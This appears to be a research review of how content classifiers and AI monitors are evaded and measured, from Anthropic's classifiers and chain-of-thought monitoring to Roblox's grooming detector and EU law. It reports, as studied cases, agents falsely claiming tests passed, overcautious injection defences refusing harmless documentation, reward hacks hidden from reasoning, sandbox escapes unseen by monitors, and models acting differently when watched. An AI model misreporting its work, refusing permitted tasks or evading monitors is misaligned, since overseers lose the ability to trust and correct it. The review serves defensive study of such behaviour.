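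The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the newer implementation of the two-classifier design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer requests. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

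### Better judgement or harder work

Some of these features should make a classifier less dependent on wording. Harmless examples that share vocabulary with harmful ones stop it from relying on vocabulary alone, and translations and paraphrases teach it that the label stays the same when the phrasing changes. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection at a fixed false alarm rate. Larger classifiers also did better, and larger prompt classifiers lost less accuracy than smaller ones on forms of attack left out of training. We would expect these results if the classifiers had learned more about content and less about particular phrasings, though controlled edits would test this more directly.

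Reading the answer with the prompt helps because a classifier that sees only half of an exchange may lack the information to recognise harm, however well its developers train it. Cunningham and colleagues let their prompt classifier read the whole exchange, and it did better without special training.

Other features make evasion slower without improving the classifier's judgement. A lower threshold forces attackers to make more changes but causes more false alarms. A safeguards report from Anthropic lists access controls, later review of conversations and rapid responses to new jailbreaks alongside the live classifiers. Closing an account delays the attacker but leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas retraining on a newly discovered attack does improve it, though perhaps only against that attack.

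The cascade is meant to save money, and its weak point, as in other cascades, is the first stage. In the final system, the probe is the only check on about 94.5% of exchanges. Anthropic argues, perhaps correctly, that a model's internal states are harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. However, the earlier tests on cleaned and paraphrased requests showed that some probes respond to the form of a request.

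Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a further layer of monitoring by having Claude write a short safety assessment of the conversation after each answer. With Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier supplied the reference labels, a harmful conversation that neither method flagged would not have counted as a miss.

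Searching for weaknesses now takes much less effort. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated tester and compared it with the human contests it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the program beat the human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons within 48 hours. It matched them in the other one, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one of the human contests, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

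The hours people needed in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with a capable AI model would need now. Defenders can also run the same kind of program before release and train on the attacks it finds. How much this helps will depend on whether that training also protects against other attacks.

### What a mathematical certificate covers

A test that finds no way to evade a classifier shows only that the testers failed to find one, however long they tried. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for a guarantee that a guard model will flag every case in a defined region.

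A guard model of the kind they studied turns a text into a list of d numbers, x, and its last step converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b)

The function σ rises steadily, so the lowest score in a region comes from the lowest weighted sum. Kezins and colleagues took the number lists of known harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. The lowest sum in the box is

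z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the guard model flags every point in the box. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and b = 0. In the box, the first number ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.4. Then z_min = 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box has a certificate. If the second number can go up to 1.5, the lowest score falls to 0.38 and the box no longer has a certificate.

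The study trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. Every certificate failed, even with several smaller boxes. These failures tell us little more than we would learn by running the models on the texts. The models had given some of the 10,000 texts scores as low as 0.002, and no box that contains a missed text can get a certificate. Some boxes also described harm poorly. The single box for Llama covered only 23% of new harmful texts, while the one for GPT-2 also included many harmless ones.

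Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful texts and calculated the share of each distribution that lay above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Yet GPT-2 was the worst of the three at telling harmful from harmless texts (an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama). The certificate does not measure false alarms. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but it also raised the proportion of harmless test texts that BERT flagged from 6% to 59%, according to the published precision and recall.

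The largest gap is that the proof covers only the last step of the guard model, after the rest of the network has converted the text into x. An evader changes the text, and the proof does not rule out that a reworded harmful message will produce an x outside the certified region. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 texts get no certificate. They also cannot turn a failing point in a box back into a message that someone could examine. A guarantee against evasion would have to cover every rewording that keeps a message's purpose, and nobody has yet found a mathematical description of that set.

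## Monitors that read the transcripts of AI agents

A chat log contains only what the participants wrote. An AI agent's transcript also contains its tool calls, which are the commands and requests it sent to other software, and the results that came back. It often includes the reasoning the agent wrote before acting (its "chain of thought"). Someone who writes a harmful message can usually find other words for it, but an agent that deletes a database has to run a command that deletes it, and the software that runs the command can log it.

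The model writes the messages and the reasoning, so these are the agent's account of its work. It also writes the tool calls, but other software carries them out and writes the results. Together, the calls and results are a record of what happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

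### When the account and the record disagree

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that prints dates in the wrong order, and to check the fix with the project's 12 tests. The transcript looks like this:

| Entry | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks for the fix and a test run |
| 2 | Agent, tool call | Opens the file with the date function |
| 3 | Software, result | Returns the contents of the file |
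| 4 | Agent, tool call | Swaps the day and the month |
| 5 | Software, result | Confirms that it saved the file |
| 6 | Agent, message | Reports that the dates are fixed and all 12 tests pass |

An agent may report a fix and claim that it ran the tests when it never did. A monitor that read only this last message would find nothing wrong, and neither would a classifier trained on hostile or suspicious language. A monitor that compared the message with the tool calls would find no test run to support the claim. The fix may still be correct, and the false claim may be a mistake, since the transcript doesn't show why the agent made it.

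Once a monitor has identified the claim, checking it takes little understanding of language. The monitor looks for a test run after the last change to the code, confirms that the run included all 12 tests, and reads how many passed. An agent can satisfy this check by running the tests, which is what the user wanted. But an agent with permission to edit the tests can also change what counts as a pass, so the monitor must also check whether the test files changed.

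A record can also show that an agent's account is wrong when the agent has no reason to doubt it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. An agent could therefore have reported in good faith that it had attacked a simulated target, even though its tool calls contained the addresses of real machines.

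Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had left out, from runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

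The first scan used a surface feature, but an agent that contacts another machine over the internet can hardly avoid leaving it in a complete log. The feature was also extremely common in harmless transcripts, so it was useful only for deciding what to read next. The original search missed the fourth incident because the set didn't include that incident's transcripts, so a better classifier would not have helped.

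### Trigger words in agents' own defences

Agents read web pages, emails and files that may contain prompt injections, so developers train models to resist these planted instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examines whether two such defences had taught models to recognise attacks or only the vocabulary of attacks. In these tests the agent itself refuses, without a separate monitor, but it can learn the same kinds of shallow cue as a guard model because its developers train it on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text.

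One defence, StruQ, uses markers to separate instructions from the material an agent reads, and trains the model on that format. The other, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer safe answers over ones that carry out an attack. Li and Zhao gave the defended models 61 harmless passages of technical documentation that contained words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half the passages were about security.

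| Model | Refused, general technical text | Refused, security text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 21 of 30 (70%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 1 of 30 (3%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 2 of 30 (7%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |

The StruQ model refused at the same rate whatever the subject. It rejected a note on how to ignore spacing when comparing two versions of a file. The SecAlign models accepted nearly all the trigger words in general text but often refused when the same words appeared beside security terms. SecAlign is a separate method, not StruQ with further training, so the table doesn't show one defence improving. Li and Zhao concluded that SecAlign had replaced a reaction to single words with a reaction to combinations of words, which is a narrower but still shallow cue.

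Li and Zhao picked passages to expose this failure, choosing ones that the undefended model had handled and a defended one had refused, so the percentages are not general error rates. The same problem affects their most striking claim, that the defences made Llama-3 worse at refusing attacks. The undefended model refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, compared with 37.4% for StruQ and 26.7% for SecAlign. But 160 of those attacks were in the test because the undefended model had refused them and a defended model had not, so the choice of examples produced much of the gap.

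Their results on 97 everyday agent tasks don't have this flaw. Without a defence, Llama-3 produced a valid first action in 97% of the tasks, compared with 53% with SecAlign and 23% with StruQ. Before its first action, the agent had read only its instructions and the task, so trigger words in a document can't explain the failures. The SecAlign model mostly failed by refusing, and the StruQ model by writing commands that the software couldn't interpret. Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcut learning. That is plausible for the refusals, but the garbled commands could also mean that the training had damaged the model's ability to use tools.

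A refusal can make an agent fail the whole task. The software around the agent treated each refusal as a temporary error and retried, up to a limit of ten steps, but the agent often refused every time. Mistral-7B ran out of steps in 49.5% of tasks without a defence and in 99.0% with SecAlign. For Llama-3, SecAlign raised the share from 13.4% to 36.1%.

The study's completion rates have a weakness much like the one in the date example. For every model, the share of completed tasks and the share that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so no tasks are counted as finished incorrectly. According to the paper, a run ends when the agent declares itself finished, even if the result is wrong. "Completed" therefore seems to mean only that the agent said it was done.

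False alarms from a separate monitor would accumulate over a long task, as they do over a long chat. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless action, it would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-action tasks.

### How training can remove the cue and leave the conduct

Models often write down what they are about to do and why. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that this gives monitors a chance to detect intent to misbehave. They also warned that this chance may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

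The danger is easiest to see with reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes half the time, and a hack always passes. The developers then subtract 0.8 points whenever the written reasoning mentions a hack.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
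|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning does not favour either kind of hack. With it, unmentioned hacks get the highest reward, so they become more common. The model does not have to plan a deception for this to happen. Some attempts happen to leave out the incriminating sentence, and training reinforces them. The model loses no reward by leaving out the sentence, but it would lose half a point on average by giving up the hack.

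Something similar happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As training went on, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

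If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop in vocabulary must therefore have come from reasoning that still disclosed a hack but used fewer of the usual terms. A developer who tracked only those terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. A monitor that searched for them would have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that could follow the reasoning.

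In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. It does not show whether the penalty also caused the 26% increase, since a model may discover more hacks during training anyway. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

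A model comes under pressure to evade its monitor when developers train it on the monitor's verdicts or repeatedly choose the version with the fewest flags. Using the monitor only to observe does not create this pressure. Penalising hacks found in the files and test results would be safer, because the model would have to change the files or results to avoid the penalty. However, a flawed check of the files would still reward any hack it missed.

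### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Some actions are hard to judge without knowing their purpose. An agent that deletes a test file may be tidying up as the user asked, or it may be removing a test that its program fails. A monitor may be able to distinguish these cases if it receives the user's request or the agent's reasoning, but not if it receives only the deletion.

But an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. In such cases, the agent's actions contain too little evidence to contradict a harmless explanation.

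Google's figures give an idea of how much an absence of suspicious reasoning should reassure a monitor. Suppose that an agent's actions put the odds of a hack at 1 to 2, or 0.5, and that its reasoning does not mention one. If reasoning almost never mentions a hack when there isn't one, the silence multiplies the odds by the share of hacks that go unmentioned:

at the start of the training run: 0.5 × 0.112 ≈ 0.06

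at the end: 0.5 × 0.364 ≈ 0.18

With a threshold of 0.1, a monitor should pass the early model's transcript and flag the later model's. If its developers had set it up using the early model and never updated it, it would pass both, because it would give the missing words too much weight as evidence of innocence. The same error occurs in the earlier worked example, where the offender avoided a telltale word.

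Two abilities determine how much of its reasoning a model can leave unwritten. The first is doing difficult work without writing down the steps. A model that can't do this has to leave some trace of a complicated plan. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains.

AISI found that both abilities are growing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it concluded from tests on unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 gave some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without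 writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted, and AISI gave no figure for that.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of the same two abilities. It reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but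 expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers do most of these things to make models more capable, so these causes would be hard to avoid.

Developers may also fail to notice the change. Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet.

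### Checking actions and outcomes

If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on its actions. AISI tested a monitor that received only actions, and asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and an unnamed newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, did so in 32%.

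The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. When asked to escape, the model therefore did so undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is the better guide to what it can do once it tries. Neither figure estimates how often it would try to escape in ordinary use.

The monitor did much better when escape was complicated, and according to 凤凰网科技, it detected nearly every case that required the most complex operations. One likely reason is that a long series of actions, like a long chat, gives a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. If so, better containment and better monitoring reinforce each other, because a sandbox that takes more steps to leave also produces more evidence.

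Checks on outcomes ignore the agent's explanation altogether. In the date example, the user's own system could run the 12 tests on a clean copy of the project. If a task should change one record in a database, software could compare the database before and after the task. These checks don't use the text of any message, so rewording a message can't affect them.

Outcome checks also have limits. A reward hack passes the tests by definition, so an outcome check is only as good as its description of the desired outcome. Many tasks, including most research and advice, have no such description. A check may also miss an agent that copies confidential data, because copying can leave every file unchanged. A check that runs after the task can reveal damage but not prevent it. The ban on specified actions that Amer and colleagues discussed works earlier, but developers have to list the actions in advance.

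A monitor that receives the user's request, the reasoning, and all the tool calls and results can use them together to check whether each action served the request and whether the final report matches the record. But the record can be very long, and a monitor that reads all of it can still rely on shallow cues, as Kale and Vishwanath found with prompt-injection probes.

### Outside assessments in 2026

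*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the agent has acted, from blocking measures, including sandboxes and some classifiers, which can stop an action before it takes effect.

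METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of that report on misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

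The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's account of its monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. The criticism is more convincing because Anthropic could have blocked it, but the agreement that risk is low depends heavily on what Anthropic chose to write down.

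A judgement based on limited capabilities also needs frequent updating. A main claim of Anthropic's report, which mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and one other model, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. AISI's sandbox result, from four months later, measures one such capability in the newer Mythos 5.2.

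AISI had expected this trend. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations, and warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December, AISI still considered monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. AISI also found in its tests that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, which makes a good test result harder to trust.

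monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims about its monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents. Another is that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and a third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The claim about coverage is the easiest to overlook, because a monitor's measured recall includes only the transcripts it receives. Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that its first search never reached. Apollo Research, the evaluation group behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

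## What is known from systems in use and from real offenders

There is little evidence of whether offenders evade monitors in practice, or how often they succeed. Such evidence has to come from platforms, police and courts, and platforms publish few details about their monitors. A monitor on a company's servers also can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the participants' devices can decrypt.

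Even the platform doesn't know about most of the cases it misses. In the earlier example of a million conversations, five of the 989,906 that the monitor didn't flag were harmful. Reviewers who read unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 200,000 to expect to find one of them. They could start with conversations that scored just below the threshold, but a successful evasion may have a very low score.

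User reports are an easier way to estimate a monitor's recall. Suppose users report 200 conversations that moderators confirm as grooming, and the monitor had already flagged 120 of them. This suggests a recall of 60%, but only if the reported conversations resemble the unreported ones. A child who trusts the offender may never report anything, and crude sexual approaches are easier for both children and monitors to detect, so the true recall would probably be lower.

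Lawsuits describe a few more cases. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) mentions a lawsuit filed in Iowa against the gaming platform Roblox, alleging that a 13-year-old girl was introduced to an adult predator. An allegation like this doesn't show whether a monitor read the conversation or what score it gave.

The number of reports that platforms file is a poor measure of abuse, because it depends on what they look for and what they can read. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives figures from NCMEC, the US centre that collects these reports, for cases concerning the EU:

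| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports of child sexual abuse | 1,503,000 | 1,344,000 | 951,000 |
| Reports from chat, messaging and email services | 1,015,000 | 832,000 | 344,000 |
| Grooming reports | 7,691 | 32,303 | 106,069 |

Reports from chat, messaging and email services fell by 59% in 2024. NCMEC attributes the overall drop in reports partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Grooming reports more than tripled that year. Neither change shows whether abuse itself became more or less common.

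### Altered wording on a live-streaming platform

The clearest evidence of evasion outside the laboratory comes from LiveMe, an app where viewers write in a shared chat during live video broadcasts. Lykousas and Patsakis collected 39.4 million messages from 291,487 broadcasts between July 2016 and June 2018. An earlier study had identified all the broadcasters as producers of adult content.

Lykousas and Patsakis searched the LiveMe messages for the sexual terms in the LIWC dictionary. The terms most frequent in the Perverted Justice chats hardly appeared, often with fewer than five exact matches, so they inferred that LiveMe had an automatic word filter. They then trained a model that represents each word by its fragments and the words near it, so that different spellings of a word end up close together. They found many altered forms close to the missing terms. The most common form of one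 term appeared 14,728 times, in messages from 5,754 users. Some messages that appeared to be sexual requests contained only emojis.

The researchers concluded that viewers were getting around the filter. They were probably right, but the same pattern could arise without any adaptation. Suppose that, without a filter, viewers would write a term 1,000 times in its usual spelling and 50 times in an altered one, through habit or careless typing. A filter that blocked the usual spelling would leave only the 50 altered messages, even if nobody changed their behaviour. If half of the blocked viewers tried again with a different spelling, 550 altered messages would remain. In both cases, researchers who saw only the published messages would find only altered spellings.

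Records from before the filter began would help to separate these explanations, as would a log of blocked messages and what their senders wrote next. Researchers could also check how often viewers altered similar words that the filter allowed. Lykousas and Patsakis had no such comparison, and some of the forms they found are also ordinary English words. The altered forms are so numerous and varied that it is hard to believe that nobody adapted, but the data can't show how much of the altered wording was a response to the filter rather than ordinary slang.

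It is also uncertain how many of these viewers were grooming children, because nobody verified the broadcasters' ages or labelled individual conversations. Lykousas and Patsakis used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same chats. Sexual requests were the main topic in 19% of the 64,104 broadcasts they analysed this way, and they treated this topic as grooming. It often appeared alongside another topic that included words about children, blocking users and the police. They read some messages from that second topic and found viewers objecting to the harassment of minors. Some of the targets were therefore probably children, but adults making sexual requests to other adults would have had the same reason to get past the filter.

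Changing the spelling of a word may get it past a word filter, but we can infer little from this about monitors that learn from whole conversations.

### How Roblox's Sentinel works

Roblox introduced a more elaborate monitor, Sentinel, in late 2024 and released its code in August 2025. Roblox (2025) describes a system that processes more than six billion chat messages a day, in one-minute snapshots. Sentinel converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its meaning and style. It then compares this embedding with two collections of examples, one harmless and one harmful, using cosine similarity:

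similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel discards messages that don't clearly resemble either collection. In Roblox's example, asking where someone is from matches the harmful collection. Children ask each other this all the time, so one match means very little. Roblox therefore sends a user's chats to a human analyst only if the pattern continues. The code's documentation, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), accordingly describes a tool that collects recent observations from a single source.

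To combine the scores, Sentinel measures their skewness, which is high when most scores are low and a few are much higher. The usual formula for n scores, with average s̄ and standard deviation σ, is

skewness = (1/n) × Σ [(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ σ]³

As a simplified example, suppose each message scores either 0 or 1:

| Messages scoring 1 | All messages | Average score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 9.8 |
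| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why Roblox prefers skewness to a simple count. Someone who writes ten times as much, with the same share of risky messages, gets the same result. The fourth row shows that surrounding five risky messages with hundreds of harmless ones doesn't hide them, although it makes the average score very low.

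Skewness alone would still be a poor way to flag users. A single odd message produces a high value, while someone with half risky and half harmless messages gets zero. Roblox addresses the first problem by not flagging anyone over a single message, and the second by also flagging users whose messages strongly match the harmful collection overall.

Sentinel's harmful and harmless examples both come from Roblox, so it can't separate them by recognising the website, as a detector trained on PAN-2012 can. The harmless examples also include Roblox players' slang. But they come from long-standing users with clean records, so Sentinel may learn to treat a newcomer's style as slightly suspicious.

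The 13,000 harmful examples come from conversations in which moderators had already found clear violations. When analysts confirm a new case, Roblox can add examples from it, which helps Sentinel keep up with changes in offenders' language. However, this process favours kinds of grooming that Roblox already knows how to find. If neither Sentinel nor a person detects an approach, no example of it enters the collection.

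Roblox says that Sentinel learns patterns from context and goes beyond specific words or phrases. This is plausible because Sentinel is designed to give a run of risky messages more weight than any single message. But embeddings also capture vocabulary and style, and several messages can share the same shallow cue. Controlled edits to confirmed cases would show how much Sentinel's output depends on wording, but Roblox's announcement includes no such test.

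### What Roblox reports about the cases it found

Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. That is roughly one report for every 900 million messages, based on the company's stated message volume. Roblox says these cases include attempts by suspected offenders to get around its chat filters and other safeguards, but it doesn't say how many, or distinguish attempts to evade the word filter from attempts to evade Sentinel itself.

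Roblox also credits Sentinel's proactive approach with 35% of the cases it detected in that period, and says that Sentinel often found them before a user could file a report. This is evidence that Sentinel adds something to user reports. But the 35% is a share of the cases Roblox detected, so it isn't Sentinel's recall, which is a share of all cases on the platform. If Roblox detected only half of all cases, those credited to Sentinel would be 17.5% of the total. Sentinel may also have flagged some cases that Roblox credits to another source.

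The announcement gives no recall, precision or false positive rate. Analysts review Sentinel's flags before Roblox reports anyone, so the number of harmless users they looked at can't be worked out from the number of reports. ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety software, announced that Roblox had released a public test set for a different tool, which detects personal information. A public test set for grooming would be much harder to release because it would contain children's private conversations. But Roblox could still publish, without releasing any chats, how many confirmed user reports Sentinel had already flagged.

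### What companies told the European Commission

Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary EU law, allowed messaging companies to voluntarily look for child sexual abuse despite the usual privacy rules. In return, they had to publish yearly reports that included error rates. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) covers reports from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X for 2021 and 2022. None of the five gave data on detecting grooming from text.

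Moderators at the social media app Yubo took no action on 20% of the cases that its system flagged as grooming in 2023 and on 13% in 2024. The European Commission calls the 2024 result an accuracy of 87%, but explains that this means 87 of every 100 flags were confirmed. This report calls that measure precision, and it depends on the moderators' judgement.

Precision alone does not measure how many cases a system misses. With 87 correct flags out of 100, the system caught 90% of grooming cases if there were 97 in total, but only 10% if there were 870.

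The improvement from 80% to 87% is also hard to interpret. Yubo suspended 6,780 EU accounts in 2023 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child, but identified only 3,742 cases of solicitation in 2024. These counts may not measure exactly the same thing. If they are comparable, Yubo may have improved its classifier, grooming may have become less common on the app, or Yubo may have raised the threshold for a flag. A higher threshold alone could explain both the improvement and the lower count.

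Other companies used measures that make errors look much rarer. Meta divided the decisions it reversed by the items it had acted on, which gave 0.32% in 2023 and 0.12% in 2024. These figures cover images and other material, not grooming, and they include only mistakes that led to a successful appeal. Yubo restored about 50 accounts on appeal in 2023, out of 7,720 suspended for any kind of child sexual abuse. By a measure like Meta's, Yubo's error rate would have been 0.6% instead of 20%. The rate is lower partly because moderators had already rejected many false flags before anyone lost an account, and partly because some people with a valid complaint may never appeal.

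The European Commission also cites research in which machine learning detected grooming with 92% accuracy. That figure isn't comparable to Yubo's 87%, because accuracy also counts the harmless conversations that the monitor correctly doesn't flag. In the earlier population, where 100 in a million conversations were harmful, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

### The legal position in late 2026

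The EU's exemption from its privacy rules expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Bertuzzi and Genovese (2026), in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, report that member states approved a new exemption in July. It lasts until 3 April 2028, while negotiations on a permanent law continue. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the new exemption covers grooming as well as abuse images. Detection remains voluntary.

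The new exemption does not cover communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026). In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), France objected that this wording was very broad but accepted the text so that companies could resume reporting.

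Others wanted tighter limits on scanning. In a statement circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026), Italy argued for limiting detection to known abuse material, which would rule out searching for grooming. Parliament's earlier position, summarised in the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, would have allowed searches for grooming only after a concrete report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority.

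Monitoring only reported conversations would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose one in ten reported conversations is harmful, and the monitor has the same 95% recall and 1% false positive rate used earlier. Among 1,000 reported conversations, it would raise 95 correct flags and 9 false ones, for a precision of 91%, compared with 0.9% in the whole population of a million conversations. But it would never examine a conversation that nobody reported, and grooming depends on secrecy.

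Parliament's position also required that text-scanning tools detect only patterns that point to possible abuse, without being able to "deduce the substance" of messages. The European Commission describes existing grooming detectors in similar terms. The requirement is meant to protect privacy, but it is hard to reconcile with the need for behavioural evidence. A monitor that detects an adult's attempts to isolate a child is deducing some of the substance of their conversation. Read literally, the requirement would favour monitors that rely on shallower patterns.

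### Signals outside the text

Platforms also have information that rewording a message doesn't change, such as the account's age, how many strangers it contacts and whether other users have reported it. The European Commission mentions a Meta classifier that combines language analysis with metadata, which is information about messages and accounts other than the words themselves.

Such signals can make up for evidence that an offender has removed. In the earlier worked example, dropping one word reduced the odds of harm from 0.8 to 0.004, below the threshold of 0.1. One signal from outside the text with a ratio of about 25, or two independent signals with a ratio of 5 each, would bring the odds back to the threshold.

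Lykousas and Patsakis's study of LiveMe shows how weak a single signal can be. They trained a classifier to identify broadcasts dominated by sexual requests from information such as viewers, followers, likes and the number of chat messages. The most useful feature was the share of viewers who began following the broadcaster, followed by the share who liked the broadcast. About 94% of the broadcasts dominated by sexual requests gained at least one follower, compared with 83% of the others. Gaining a follower therefore multiplies the odds that a broadcast is dominated by sexual requests by only 1.13. The exact share of viewers who followed is more informative, but the study used it to predict a label based on the chat's vocabulary, not on confirmed grooming.

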